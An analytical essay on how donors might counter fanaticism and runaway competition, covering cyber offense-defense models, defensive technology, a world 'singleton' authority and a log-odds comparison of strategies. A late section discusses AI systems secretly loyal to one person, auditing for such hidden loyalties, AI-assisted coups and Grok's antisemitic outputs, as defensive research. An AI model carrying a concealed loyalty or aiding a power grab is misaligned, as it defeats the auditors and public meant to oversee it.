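AI can multiply the effort that attackers and defenders put into finding flaws in software. A flaw that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't is called a *zero day*. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and each side finds some of them at random. If each finds 10, the attacker can expect to have nine zero days, because the defender will have found about one of the same flaws. If each finds 50, the attacker can expect 25. If each finds 90, the attacker can expect nine again, and if each finds all 100, the attacker has none.

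This model by Garfinkel and Dafoe assumes that a flaw becomes harmless as soon as the defender finds it. But someone still has to write a repair, test it and get users to install it, and AI tools can find flaws faster than people fix them. If we change the model so that defenders fix in time only a fifth of the flaws they find, the attacker can use 45 flaws when each side finds 50, and 80 when each side finds all 100. In this version, more effort on both sides always helps the attacker unless defenders fix more than half of the flaws they find. A donor who wants to improve cybersecurity might therefore do more good by paying for repairs than for another tool that finds flaws.

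If attackers and defenders use similar AI tools to search for software flaws, they may find mostly the same ones, which leaves attackers with fewer zero days (flaws that defenders don't yet know about). And if the tools become good enough to find most flaws before developers release the software, defenders might not have to keep catching up with attackers.

However, *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper about organizations with outdated technology, points out that the favorable result depends on companies investing in defense. In the original model, an attacker who finds 90 flaws has 81 zero days if the defender finds only 10. Some large companies are willing to pay for the best protection available, but a small hospital may not be able to afford it.

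An attacker's AI could both strengthen attacks and make the defender's AI less effective, as it does in the model in *The Adversarial Discount* (2026). In that model, the second effect is zero when the defender has no AI and grows as the defender invests in it. Measuring the balance between attack and defense early in the race could therefore make defense look more promising than it will be later.

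It isn't clear how to measure the balance between attack and defense. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several things people mean by it, including how likely attacks are, how much damage they do and how much each side has to spend. It concludes that working out which side has the advantage is probably not very useful, since better technology and policy can help defenders either way.

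For suffering risks, the most important thing to protect may be advanced AI. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* recommends information security to keep it out of fanatics' hands. But secure software also protects fanatics. The United States and Israel used four zero days in Windows to attack Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz with the Stuxnet program. If Microsoft had already fixed those flaws, the attack would have been much harder.

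### Speeding up defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants people to develop defensive technology faster than offensive technology, without giving more power to central authorities. He calls this "d/acc", where the "d" stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential, and "acc" for acceleration. In *d/acc* (2025), he imagines how this approach might stop a pandemic in 2042. People carry pocket devices that detect the virus in a single breath, and buildings filter their air. Scientists publish vaccine instructions that any modern medical facility can follow. When 60 percent of people put on a mask or stay home after a positive test, the outbreak dies out.

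Buterin also argues that when defending is easy, small communities can govern themselves, whereas easy attack leaves people in constant danger, so someone can offer to protect them and then stay in charge permanently. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, quotes Buterin's favorite example, Switzerland, which is hard to invade because of its mountains but trades freely with its neighbors.

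But mountains don't reliably produce good governments. Afghanistan's mountains have helped its people wear down several foreign armies, and the Taliban rule the country today. Defensible terrain may help tolerant people stay tolerant without making others tolerant. Buterin does want defenses that individuals and communities can use, rather than ones that mainly protect rulers. That distinction matters because a missile shield protects whoever runs the country, while an air filter protects anyone who breathes the air.

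One reason for a donor to fund defensive technology is that it can spread without an agreement. Someone who installs better locks, for example, has no reason to remove them. Buterin argues that slowing technology down, by contrast, is unstable unless a government controls everything, because whoever cheats gets ahead. He accepts that nuclear non-proliferation has succeeded so far but doesn't think such restraint can work forever.

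But markets alone may not provide enough defense. Nielsen notes that safety and security are often public goods, which people undersupply because much of the benefit goes to others. For instance, someone who pays to clean the air in a restaurant also protects everyone its customers meet afterwards. Nielsen says Buterin doesn't really explain how to change the incentives. Philanthropists could therefore help by funding defense, although companies and governments already spend heavily on some kinds, such as cybersecurity. Nielsen also wonders how much innovation a society might have to give up for better defense.

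The critique that Buterin found most compelling is that there may not be enough time. If people build human-level AI within three years and superintelligence three years later, they can't first spend decades making the world easier to defend. He responds with two proposals that would slow dangerous AI down. One would make people legally liable for the harm their AI causes, and would also make owners of equipment liable if an AI hijacks it to cause a catastrophe. This would give everyone with a large computer system a reason to secure it.

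If liability weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips could contain a component that stops them unless three international bodies all sign an approval each week. Nobody could approve one chip without approving them all. This might gain time, but it is far from decentralized defense, since any one of the three bodies could shut down most of the world's AI.

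Buterin also thinks armies are the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe, and governments usually exempt their armies from safety rules. Defensive technology could still limit the damage if an army made a mistake. But filters and liability rules would do little to prevent the slower danger of painful production methods outcompeting humane ones.

### Defending star systems

Space could make defense much easier because attackers have to travel so far. Forethought argues that if star systems are easy enough to defend, whoever settles them first could keep them indefinitely. Owners might trade some systems or give them away, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the original one. If systems were allocated by "finders keepers", the most powerful groups at the time would take nearly everything. An auction would favor whoever was richest.

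This division could happen soon after AI starts to speed up technological progress. In minutes or hours, the sun probably puts out enough energy to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to every other reachable galaxy. Each craft could carry an AI and tiny robots that build industry on arrival.

Earlier defensive advantages didn't last. Castles protected their owners until attackers developed better weapons, and armies eventually found ways past trenches. Forethought suggests that space could be different if defense still has the advantage once civilization has invented essentially everything it can, because no new weapon would then change the balance. No one today can know what the best possible weapons would be, so this argument supports the possibility of permanent defense without showing that it is likely.

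Carlsmith is surprised by how confidently people tell him that defense will dominate in space. If they're wrong, locusts are even more dangerous, because an altruist couldn't hold them off with a small share of his resources. He would have to keep building weapons, since locusts wouldn't agree to stop.

One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thinks defense is about 80 percent likely to dominate in most respects, and therefore estimates that ignoring locusts would lose roughly 20 percent of the future's value. The commenter argues that resources in space are far apart and hard to reach quickly, so whoever arrives first can defend them using a small fraction of what they yield. A serious counterargument, which the commenter also mentions, is that the most efficient structures in space may be too large to dodge incoming projectiles, in which case settlers would have to choose between productivity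 and safety.

Another danger is vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which a bubble with different laws of physics expands at nearly the speed of light and destroys everything in its path. The same commenter puts the chance that someone could trigger it at around 40 percent, based on reports from the best-informed people they have heard from. Distance and fortifications would offer little protection, so everyone would need to police everyone else's territory, which defense-dominance is supposed to make unnecessary.

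These percentages are personal guesses, and the 20 percent figure measures the wrong thing for a donor concerned about suffering. It is based on the assumption that locusts would ruin everything if attack were easy and nothing if defense were easy. But easy defense could also prevent outsiders from stopping suffering in other regions. Another commenter worries that if a distant offshoot of civilization began causing suffering on a huge scale, others couldn't fight a just war to stop it.

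### Fanatics behind strong defenses

The main objection to making defense easier is that fanatical regimes may never end if invasion becomes impossible and AI lets rulers crush every rebellion. Foreign armies ended the Nazi and Khmer Rouge regimes. Fanatical regimes could also do great harm without expanding. Even the 1 percent share of the universe that worries Althaus and colleagues would be vast, since 1 percent of the Milky Way alone contains at least a billion stars.

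Suppose a fanatical regime holds 1 percent of all resources, and everyone else unites to overthrow it. They have a 99 percent chance of winning if k is 1, an 83 percent chance if k is 20, and a 9 percent chance if k is 1,000. If they are willing to commit only a tenth of their resources, their chances fall to 91, 33 and 1 percent. Even moderately strong defense can protect a cruel regime from opponents who dislike it but don't want to commit much to removing it.

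Outsiders are often reluctant to go to war to stop atrocities. The United States, for example, might never have joined World War II if Japan hadn't attacked it. Althaus and colleagues give several possible reasons for this reluctance, including isolationism, respect for national sovereignty and fear of seeming hostile to another culture or religion. People may also doubt that digital minds can suffer, in which case few would go to war to protect them.

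Strong defense also makes it less dangerous for a regime to run its country badly, because a regime that falls behind economically no longer risks losing a war to a richer neighbor. Once all territory has owners, such a regime might never lose any of its share of space, in which case the values of the original owners would matter enormously.

Easier conquest wouldn't necessarily reduce suffering. Suppose fanatics with 10 percent of all resources fight everyone else for everything, and neither side has a defensive advantage. According to the formula, the fanatics have a 10 percent chance of winning it all. With strong defense, they would certainly keep their 10 percent but gain nothing more. If suffering is proportional to how much they hold, the expected amount is the same either way, apart from what the war itself causes.

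The effect of strong defense depends on whether fanatics would do better or worse in war than expected given their resources. In a collapsing state, where fanatics seem to do better, defenses for towns and moderate groups could keep them from taking over. Against a coalition of stronger states, strong defense would save fanatics from a war they would probably lose. It may also save many other people, since Althaus and colleagues caution that trying to disempower fanatics regardless of the consequences would itself risk conflict.

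Threats are a problem even if nobody can invade. A ruler who wants concessions can threaten to torture people or digital minds in his own territory, and strong defenses would let him carry out the threat safely. His targets could protect their land but would still have to choose between giving in and letting his victims suffer. Strong defenses prevent extortion only when the threat is to take or destroy what the target has.

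Decentralized defense raises the same problem on a smaller scale. If individuals could protect themselves from any government, dictators would have far less power over them. But someone with a secure computer could also secretly run suffering digital minds on it. Animals and digital minds can't usually buy defenses, so technology that protects their owners' property may keep out people trying to help the animals or minds. Enforcing a ban on cruelty would then require inspectors with a right to enter, which owners would have to grant before their defenses became too strong to overcome.

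## A common authority that ends races

Inspectors can enter a powerful state against its will only if someone stronger backs them. Bostrom argues that if competition would otherwise destroy what people value, the only lasting remedy is a *singleton*, a world with one decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an authority could limit how fast people expand, how often they copy digital minds and which weapons they build, and it could punish anyone who broke the rules. It could also do more harm than any government in history if fanatics controlled it.

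### Why one country can't do it alone

Bostrom doubts that a society could prevent minds that care only about multiplying from appearing. Software could check each copy of a mind against the original, but minds change as they learn, and preventing all such changes would require a static society in which nobody could experiment. It is probably too late anyway, because some people alive today would gladly make as many copies of themselves as they could.

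He puts more hope in taxes and subsidies that favor valuable ways of life. Markets alone probably wouldn't protect these ways of life. Millions of people might want minds like their own to exist in the distant future, but each person's contribution would make almost no difference, so most would leave it to others to contribute.

A country that adopted such taxes alone would grow more slowly. If it started with half of the world's power and fell behind by 2 percent per generation, its share would drop to 12 percent after 100 generations and to less than 2 percent after 200. Selection would continue between countries even though it had stopped within this one. A singleton could accept slower growth because no rival could overtake it.

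Japan shows how outsiders can undo a country's restraint. While it was largely isolated, its rulers almost completely suppressed the use of guns. Finnveden and colleagues recount that the government began to rearm after an American fleet arrived in 1853, presumably because it feared the foreigners' weapons.

Bostrom may go too far in saying that only a singleton could control evolution. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* lists three things that could free people from competitive pressure: a world government, strong coordination among many actors, and a strong defensive advantage. A stable enough alliance would count as a singleton in Bostrom's sense, so the main exception to his claim is a strong defensive advantage. A country that nobody could conquer might keep its taxes and its territory, although its share of a growing total would still shrink.

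Assadi argues that people can be very confident of avoiding a future shaped by competition only if they are very confident that at least one of these three conditions will arise. If each has a 50 percent chance of arising when the ones before it fail, there is a 12.5 percent chance that none does. Bostrom doesn't claim to know that a future shaped by competition would be bad. If Millidge is right that competition helps keep values decent, a singleton would remove that benefit.

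### World government, a dominant power or a narrow agency

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says a singleton must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that stayed almost invisible in daily life could qualify. Even a moral code might qualify if people everywhere enforced it by treating those who followed it better than those who didn't. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

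A full world government could stop more kinds of selection than any other form of authority. If it chose to, it could end wars between its members, tax cruel production methods, limit the copying of minds and divide up space before settlers raced for it. Stopping hateful ideas from spreading would be harder, because a government that censors fanatics can also censor their critics.

A single state or company might instead become so strong that nobody could challenge it. The United States came closest after the Cold War, but North Korea and Iran kept their governments and their nuclear programs. Advanced AI could create a much larger gap in power. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution with a loyal AI workforce could watch everyone else with little effort. It would mainly need to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength or leaving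 to settle space. Such an institution would have good reason to stop others from conquering but little reason to stop competition that didn't threaten it.

A narrow agency would control only a few dangerous activities, such as training the most advanced AI, copying digital minds or launching interstellar probes. Controls on nuclear weapons are a partial precedent. Governments have restricted uranium exports and monitored nuclear programs since the 1940s, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today. But North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons, and the inspectors could not use force to stop it.

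| Authority | Selection it could stop | Selection likely to continue |
|---|---|---|
| World government | Conquest, races for space, uncontrolled copying, growth through cruel methods | Contests for office, and the spread of ideas unless it censors them |
| Dominant state or company | Conquest, and any rivalry that threatens it | Economic, religious and political competition that it tolerates |
| Narrow agency | Competition through the activities on its list | Most economic growth, persuasion and politics |

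An agency with a narrow mandate may still have to be powerful. To stop a superpower from copying minds, it would have to be stronger than the superpower, and it could then use that strength for other purposes. It might also need very broad surveillance. If an ordinary computer could run suffering minds, for example, an agency enforcing a ban on such minds would have to monitor every computer.

### Competition inside, stagnation and escape

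A world without rival states would still have rival politicians, companies and religions. Assadi points out that people might deliberately choose a future with some competition, as when a government lets companies compete for customers. Competition is dangerous when it changes the authority itself. If the most ruthless officials keep winning promotion, the authority's values will get worse even though it has no outside rival. Bostrom says a singleton could allow experiments because it could step in later if one turned out badly, but that works only if the people in charge still have good values by then.

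Stagnation is another danger. When a country with a ruinous economic system falls behind its neighbors, its people have a reason to change course and an example to follow. A singleton would have no neighbors to provide either. Finnveden and colleagues describe how an institution could make itself more stable by preventing its AI systems from considering ideas that might change their values. In the extreme, it could halt philosophy or even all technological progress.

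A world whose rules never change might be poor and dull without being cruel, so the risk of suffering depends mainly on which practices become permanent. If a world authority had fixed its moral rules permanently in 2020, factory farming might have continued indefinitely. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could contain a variety of societies, so that people could compare them and learn from the best. But the singleton would then have to prevent the fastest-growing society from taking over the others.

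Some groups might also escape into space. Bostrom proposes giving every settler a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws. One law would require the settlers' descendants to have the same desire, and another would require stricter checks as technology improved. The checks would have to be extremely reliable, because even one defector that valued only growth could multiply. If a million probes each had a one-in-a-million chance of defecting, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one did.

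Bostrom would therefore let the singleton postpone large-scale settlement until it could control the settlers. Waiting would do little harm from the standpoint of suffering, but the authority would have to exist before anyone left. Finnveden and colleagues warn that if many independent groups set off in different directions, global coordination could become permanently impossible. Even a perfectly obedient civilization could meet a stronger alien one, although Carlsmith guesses that no other civilization is within reach.

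### Too much control or too little

Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require considerable limits on competition, at least to keep locusts from gaining power. But he compares such limits to Cronus swallowing his children because of a prophecy that one would overthrow him. To stop future rivals while they are still weak, an authority would have to act against beings that had not yet harmed anyone. It could easily make mistakes, or call any opponent a future threat.

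He also warns that people who favor more control tend to picture their favorite version of it, but may get one that is incompetent, stagnant or totalitarian. The fair comparison is between the authority people would probably create and the competition that would probably happen without it.

This competition might be less bleak than it sounds if the locusts are conscious. Carlsmith suggests that they would have to be highly intelligent to build spaceships and defeat rivals, and that consciousness might come with any mind intelligent enough to understand itself. This would reassure someone who feared an empty universe, but not necessarily the donor, because conscious locusts could suffer.

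### How ten years in power could become permanent

An authority wouldn't need a plan to rule forever, because it could use each period in power to secure another twice as long. The philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote the Forethought essay on how early events could have permanent effects, calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Suppose the first stage lasts ten years and the authority has a 10 percent chance of losing power in each stage. It then has a 35 percent chance of surviving ten stages, or about 10,000 years, and a 12 percent chance of surviving 20 stages, or about ten million years. An ordinary government with a 10 percent chance of losing power every decade would have less than a 0.003 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years. If the authority also learned from experience and halved its risk at every stage, it would have about an 81 percent chance of never losing power.

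Taking power in steps is also easier than taking it all at once. Finnveden and colleagues note that rulers could spread the cost over time and wait for better technology. The rulers wouldn't have to decide at first which values to preserve. A council might promise only to keep the peace while people thought about what to do next, then become more confident in its own opinions over the centuries.

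Well-meaning rulers, like tyrants, could be tempted to hold on to power. MacAskill points out that giving up power can seem reckless if fascists might win it later. He also expects rapid progress in AI to give governments strong reasons to secure their power at least temporarily, since new inventions could include weapons that almost anyone could use. Widespread surveillance might begin as a sensible response to such weapons and remain after the danger had passed. The donor should therefore be wary of emergency powers, even those meant to be temporary.

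### When no outsiders are left

According to Bostrom, when one country's government turns bad, rival states can limit the damage by invading, taking in people who flee, developing technology that later spreads to the failing country, or inspiring its people to demand reform. None of this would be possible under a bad singleton, because there would be no rival states.

Bryan Caplan explored this danger in *The totalitarian threat* (2008). His summary of the chapter, *What the Future Holds*, describes a dilemma for totalitarian rulers. To last, a regime needs successors who believe in it. But to keep up with freer countries, it has to let those future leaders learn about the outside world, and what they learn may destroy their faith. According to Caplan, this happened to members of the Soviet Communist Party, who could see that people in other countries were richer and happier. A world government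 would solve the rulers' problem because future leaders would have no better country to compare with their own. Caplan considers movement toward world government the great political danger.

History only partly supports this argument. The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years before Vietnamese troops stopped them. But Vietnam was also a communist dictatorship, and it acted after repeated attacks across its border. Stalin and Mao both kept power until they died, and the regimes in North Korea and Iran have lasted for decades despite powerful enemies.

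Outside powers have also helped bad governments. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* notes that the Western Allies worked with Stalin against Hitler, and the United States backed coups against elected governments in Iran, Guatemala and Chile during the Cold War. But most Soviet-aligned states in Europe became democracies around 1990, and Western efforts probably sped up the change. Outsiders are therefore an unreliable safeguard, though they have mattered in some of the worst cases.

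Even an unreliable safeguard can make a large difference over time. Suppose the world has many independent powers, each with a 1 percent chance per decade of falling to fanatics, and each fanatical regime has a 20 percent chance per decade of ending. In the long run, fanatics hold about 5 percent of the powers. Now suppose a single authority has the same 1 percent chance of falling but no chance of recovery. Fanatics then have a 63 percent chance of controlling everything within 1,000 years. To keep that chance below 5 percent, the authority would have to be about 20 times as hard to capture as an ordinary power, or about 200 times as hard over 10,000 years.

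These numbers are invented, but they show why a common authority makes it more important to moderate fanaticism. AI could remove the hope of revolt as well as the hope of rescue. MacAskill expects the subjects of a future dictator to support the regime sincerely, because its rulers could design them that way. He also thinks people who become world dictators are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic, and they would never have to listen to anyone who disagreed with them.

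A good singleton could reduce fanaticism by ending great-power conflicts, which may give fanatics many of their best opportunities. A crude analysis in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* found that more than 70 percent of major revolutions between 1900 and 2010 happened during such conflicts or as a direct result of them. How the singleton comes about also matters a great deal, because people who created it after a catastrophe would be designing the most powerful institution in history while frightened and angry. Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars, and that another catastrophe could speed up the creation of a singleton.

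Estimates of the risk of long-lasting totalitarianism are rough. 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* puts the chance of a very long-lasting totalitarian regime at below 1 percent over roughly the next century, partly because it gives a dictator who tried to create one only a 5 percent chance of success. Caplan gives a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within 1,000 years and last at least 1,000 more. Neither is an estimate of how likely totalitarianism would be if a common authority already existed. That chance is presumably higher, since a tyrant could take over the authority without conquering the world.

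### Safeguards and how far anyone has tested them

The simplest safeguard is to give the authority few powers and an end date. It might control the launch of interstellar probes but have no say over religion, speech or most of the economy, and dissolve after 30 years unless its members voted to renew it. An end date would counter the gradual extension of power that MacAskill describes, but someone would still have to make the authority give up power when the date came. National constitutions have limited governments for centuries, although officials often find ways to expand their powers, and those governments have always had other countries around them, which a common authority would not have.

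Dividing control of the authority makes it harder for fanatics to capture. Suppose five bodies each have a 10 percent chance of falling to fanatics. If any three can act together, fanatics have about a 0.9 percent chance of controlling a majority. If all five must agree, fanatics have only a 0.001 percent chance of controlling the whole authority. But they have a 41 percent chance of controlling at least one body, which would let them veto any action, including action against a torturer. These odds hold only if the bodies fall independently, and one movement may capture several together. In 1933, the Nazis took over or abolished Germany's police leadership, state governments and trade unions within months.

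A right to move between regions would preserve some of the pressure that rival countries now create. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* objects that people harmed by a world government couldn't "vote with their feet". They could within a federation if its regions had different laws and nobody could close the borders between them. People already move between the states of federations such as the United States and Germany. But this wouldn't help animals, or digital minds whose owners wouldn't let them leave.

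AI systems might guard the authority against its own leaders. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* summarizes proposals by Tom Davidson and other researchers for preventing coups that use AI. Developers would write rules forbidding their systems to help with a coup, even on orders from company executives or government officials. Outsiders could read the rules, and auditors would look for AI systems that were secretly loyal to one person. Developers would also protect the systems from theft and give more people access to the most powerful ones, so that a small group couldn't monopolize them.

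Teaching AI systems to obey the law could help too, since coups are illegal. But tyrants sometimes change the law first. In March 1933, after the Nazis had arrested or intimidated many of their opponents, Germany's parliament gave Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws without it. An AI that cared only about legality might have helped him from then on. To avoid this, an AI would need to protect particular principles, such as free elections and a ban on torture, even if a legislature voted to abandon them. Whoever chose those principles would have enormous influence over the future.

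Developers have used written principles to train AI systems for several years, so they have some experience with part of this approach, but such training doesn't always prevent unexpected behavior. In July 2025, the chatbot Grok made antisemitic statements and called itself "MechaHitler". Finnveden and colleagues suggest that many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds could vote on important decisions. This would cancel out random errors, but not a flaw or secret loyalty that most of the systems shared.

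Nobody has tested these safeguards against a serious attempt to take over a government that runs on AI, let alone one with no outside rivals. Researchers could first test them in simulated coups, then check whether independent auditors can find loyalties deliberately hidden in an AI system. National governments could adopt the safeguards that pass these tests while there are still other countries to help if the safeguards fail.

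## How to choose between the strategies

Treaties, strong defenses and a common authority limit competition in different ways, but the odds formula puts them all on the same scale as a campaign against fanaticism. Taking the natural logarithm of the odds turns the formula into a sum:

log-odds after T generations = starting log-odds + sT

Moderating fanaticism lowers the starting log-odds, and limiting competition lowers sT. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two strategies in these terms, so any conclusions from one are only as reliable as the formula.

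### The break-even rule

Cutting the fanatics' starting share from 10 to 5 percent lowers the log-odds by about 0.75. Removing a fraction f of all competition lowers them by f times sT. If competition favors fanatics, limiting it therefore does more than moderation whenever

f × sT > 0.75

| Cumulative selection (sT) | Cut in competition that matches moderation |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Even ending competition does less |
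| 1 | 75% |
| 2.1 (the extremists' gains in Weimar Germany) | 36% |
| 5 | 15% |
| 10 | 7.5% |

At an sT of 5, fanatics would end up with 94.3 percent of all power if nobody acted. Either moderation or a 15 percent cut in competition would reduce this to just under 89 percent, and halving competition would reduce it to 57.5 percent. A truce that stopped all selection for 15 generations out of 100 would have the same effect as a permanent agreement that weakened selection by 15 percent.

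The threshold of 0.75 favors moderation because it assumes that a campaign halves the number of fanatics, which no campaign is likely to do. A campaign that reduced their share from 10 to 9 percent would lower the log-odds by only 0.12. At an sT of 5, cutting competition by just over 2 percent would have the same effect.

The choice depends largely on how long competition lasts. If a few people or governments permanently settle who holds power within the next decade, selection may have little time to shape values, and moderation looks better unless there is another crisis like Weimar's. If AI systems go through 120 generations before power is settled, an advantage of just over 0.6 percent per generation is enough to reach the threshold.

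Moderation can matter even if its effects on values eventually disappear. Baumann points out in *Arguments for and against moral advocacy* that new altruists could help shape a technology such as advanced AI before competition pushes values back toward some equilibrium. He is writing about spreading compassion, but the same argument applies to keeping a fanatic out of office while governments decide how to use AI.

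### When competition works against fanatics

If s is negative, competition shrinks the fanatics' share, so limiting competition helps them. At an sT of −5, their share falls from 10 percent to about 0.07 percent. Halving competition leaves them with 0.9 percent, about 12 times as much, and ending it leaves them with the full 10 percent. Moderation still helps a little, cutting their final share to less than 0.04 percent.

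A donor who doesn't know the sign of s may still have reason to limit competition, because doing so could reduce the fanatics' share by far more than it could increase it. Halving competition adds 0.8 percentage points to their share when sT is −5 and removes 37 points when sT is 5. If the two cases are equally likely, halving competition reduces their average share from 47 to 29 percent. Fanatics start as a small minority, so they have far more room to grow than to shrink. This reasoning works only if the harm they do is roughly proportional to their power. If a regime with 1 percent of the universe could do nearly as much harm as one with half of it, the 0.8-point rise would be much more worrying, because it is a twelvefold increase in the fanatics' share.

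The economic evidence suggests that fanaticism is a handicap, but it covers a short period. Carlsmith points out that people who expect liberal arrangements to keep winning are relying on only about 100 years of history. Other political strategies, perhaps ones nobody could have tried before AI, might compete better and be much worse.

The donor can avoid some of this risk by choosing which kinds of competition to limit. Suppose that over some period, war contributes 5 to sT and economic competition contributes −3. Fanatics who start with 10 percent of power would end up with 45 percent. Halving both kinds of competition would reduce this to 23 percent. Ending war alone would reduce it to 0.6 percent, while ending economic competition alone would raise it to 94 percent. These contributions are invented, but they suggest that a treaty against war and threats is safer than an agreement that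 slows all competition.

An agreement to slow AI research is hard to judge. Fanatics would probably lose a research contest, so slowing research for everyone could give them time to catch up. The main argument for such an agreement is safety.

### How each strategy changes the value of the other

At an sT of 5, moderation alone lowers the fanatics' final share by 5.6 percentage points. If someone has already halved competition, moderation lowers it by 18 points. Doing both removes 55 points, more than the 42-point sum of their separate effects. With weaker selection, the strategies partly duplicate each other. At an sT of 2, they remove 17 and 22 points separately but only 33 together.

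Limiting competition also makes the effects of moderating fanaticism last longer. So the more success a donor expects from diplomats or engineers, the more the donor should care about the values of the governments they serve.

Moderation can in turn make it easier to agree on limits on competition. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013) lists moral tolerance and weaker nationalism among the ways to avoid an arms race. The Center for Reducing Suffering expects more charitable and thoughtful political debate to make severe conflicts less likely.

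Most experiments on moderation, however, tried to reduce dislike between parties in the same country. People can become friendlier toward domestic opponents while remaining hostile to a foreign rival, and fear of the rival may even unite them. A donor who wants moderation to help diplomacy should check whether a program changes attitudes toward foreigners.

Limiting war can also moderate politics. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes several ways war between great powers strengthens fanatics. Desperate governments share weapons technology with their allies, as the Nazis did when they gave Japan designs for rockets and jet fighters. In a future war over AI, the losing side might give its most advanced systems to a fanatical ally. Wartime projects also hire quickly, which makes them harder to keep secret. Klaus Fuchs passed the Manhattan Project's bomb designs to the Soviet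 Union despite strict security. When states collapse, fanatics can seize their weapons, as ISIS did with American-supplied equipment in Iraq.

Peace may also change whom people admire. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Lower Bound on the Importance of Promoting Cooperation* (2014) suggests that when people have less to fear from violence, their heroes may be known for kindness instead of military victories. If so, a peace treaty could lower the starting share of fanatics as well as their competitive advantage.

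### What to do first

In the formula, moderation has the same effect on the final odds whenever it happens, provided its effects last. An agreement to end competition loses value with each generation of delay. When s is 0.05, a delay of 15 generations worsens the odds by as much as moderation improves them. Fifteen generations is about 375 years if a generation takes 25 years, but 15 months if AI systems design their successors every month. Agreements become much more urgent as AI development speeds up.

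Moderating fanaticism early has practical advantages, though. Reducing the fanatics' share of power from 10 to 5 percent means changing or replacing 5 percent of the people in power. Once fanatics hold half of all power, the same fall in the log-odds means changing or replacing 18 percent. By then the fanatics may also control the schools and the police.

People may also become harder to persuade. Forethought expects future technology to let people choose their beliefs and preferences precisely. A religious zealot could make his faith immune to evidence, and an extremist could prove his loyalty by making it irrevocable. Communities might also pressure ordinary people to lock in whatever the community considered moral. Moderation would then have to happen before the technology became common.

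This suggests starting now on slow work, such as court reform, verification methods and contacts between rival governments. Temporary limits on competition should come before AI systems start replacing one another quickly, and should not become permanent while fanatics still have a good chance of controlling them. Short persuasion campaigns can wait until just before a vote or treaty decision.

Much of what matters may happen after this century. Forethought estimates that the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, will fall by about a third this century, mostly because of things other than human extinction or an AI takeover. The estimate is a personal judgment. It implies that this century is extraordinarily important, but it still leaves about two-thirds of the variance for later.

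### Work on AI itself

The donor could also pay for work on AI that fits neither strategy neatly. Althaus and colleagues think this work is more neglected than political reform and plausibly has more leverage. They are most enthusiastic about preventing coups that use AI, controlling access to computing power, making AI systems less fanatical and designing forms of government that fanatics can't exploit.

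Compute governance means controlling who gets the chips that train and run advanced AI. Besides restricting exports, governments could crack down on smuggling, require chips to confirm their location, and encourage companies to build data centers in democracies, where an autocrat can't seize them. The Chinese company DeepSeek caught up with leading American reasoning models despite export controls. Althaus and colleagues remain optimistic about the controls, partly because DeepSeek's founder has called a shortage of chips a serious constraint.

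Information security matters for the same reason, since a regime that steals a finished model doesn't need the chips to train one. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites an analysis by the research organization RAND showing that AI companies are not prepared for attacks by the most capable states.

Keeping advanced AI in a democracy isn't enough if a few people there can use it to take power. One commenter on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that if an American company built superintelligence first, its chief executive or board would control it by default, and the United States would no longer be a liberal democracy, though the commenter thinks the government might step in first. The risk of such a takeover makes the safeguards against coups valuable even if no fanatical country ever catches up.

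AI character is how obedient, honest, cooperative or altruistic AI systems are, and in what circumstances. Forethought's *AI character is a big deal* says that working out what character they should have, and getting companies to build them that way, is among the most valuable things people can do today. As an extreme example, Althaus and colleagues say that even if humans lost control, a universe of "super-Buddhas" would probably contain far less suffering than one of "super-Stalins".

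They doubt that developers can give an AI good character by removing fanatical texts from its training data. Filtering doesn't work well even for narrow subjects, and an AI that had never read such texts would be worse at arguing against them. They prefer training on written principles and on extra examples of compassion and humility. They also want tests for fanatical traits. Companies could use these tests before releasing a model, and regulators could turn them into legal standards.

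Work on AI can help in several ways. Keeping the strongest systems away from fanatics lowers the fanatics' share of power. AI systems that refuse to torture or make threats would reduce the advantage of having no scruples. They would also make whatever power fanatics had less dangerous, which the formula doesn't measure. If one AI system takes over, its character may matter more than anything else the donor could influence.

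The main weakness of work on AI character is that fanatics could train AI on their own principles, such as a literal reading of a holy book. Good character in American models wouldn't help much if a fanatical regime had equally capable models, so this work depends on controlling chips and preventing theft. But export controls can increase tension between great powers, which makes agreements harder to reach. Althaus and colleagues call the line between political work and AI work somewhat artificial, since governments have to pass and enforce most of these measures.

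### Cost, neglectedness and backfire

The break-even rule compares successes of a given size, but grants usually fail. At an sT of 5, halving competition saves about 6.5 times as many percentage points as moderation, so the two are equally good bets if halving competition is about 6.5 times less likely to succeed. There are reasons to think it is much less likely to succeed than moderation. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay on arms races quotes Ted Greenwood, who concluded in 1986 that no arms-control agreement had stopped a technological change that the United States wanted and was able to pursue. The essay also mentions successful bans on blinding lasers and on chemical and biological weapons, though the Soviet Union secretly broke the ban on biological weapons for years.

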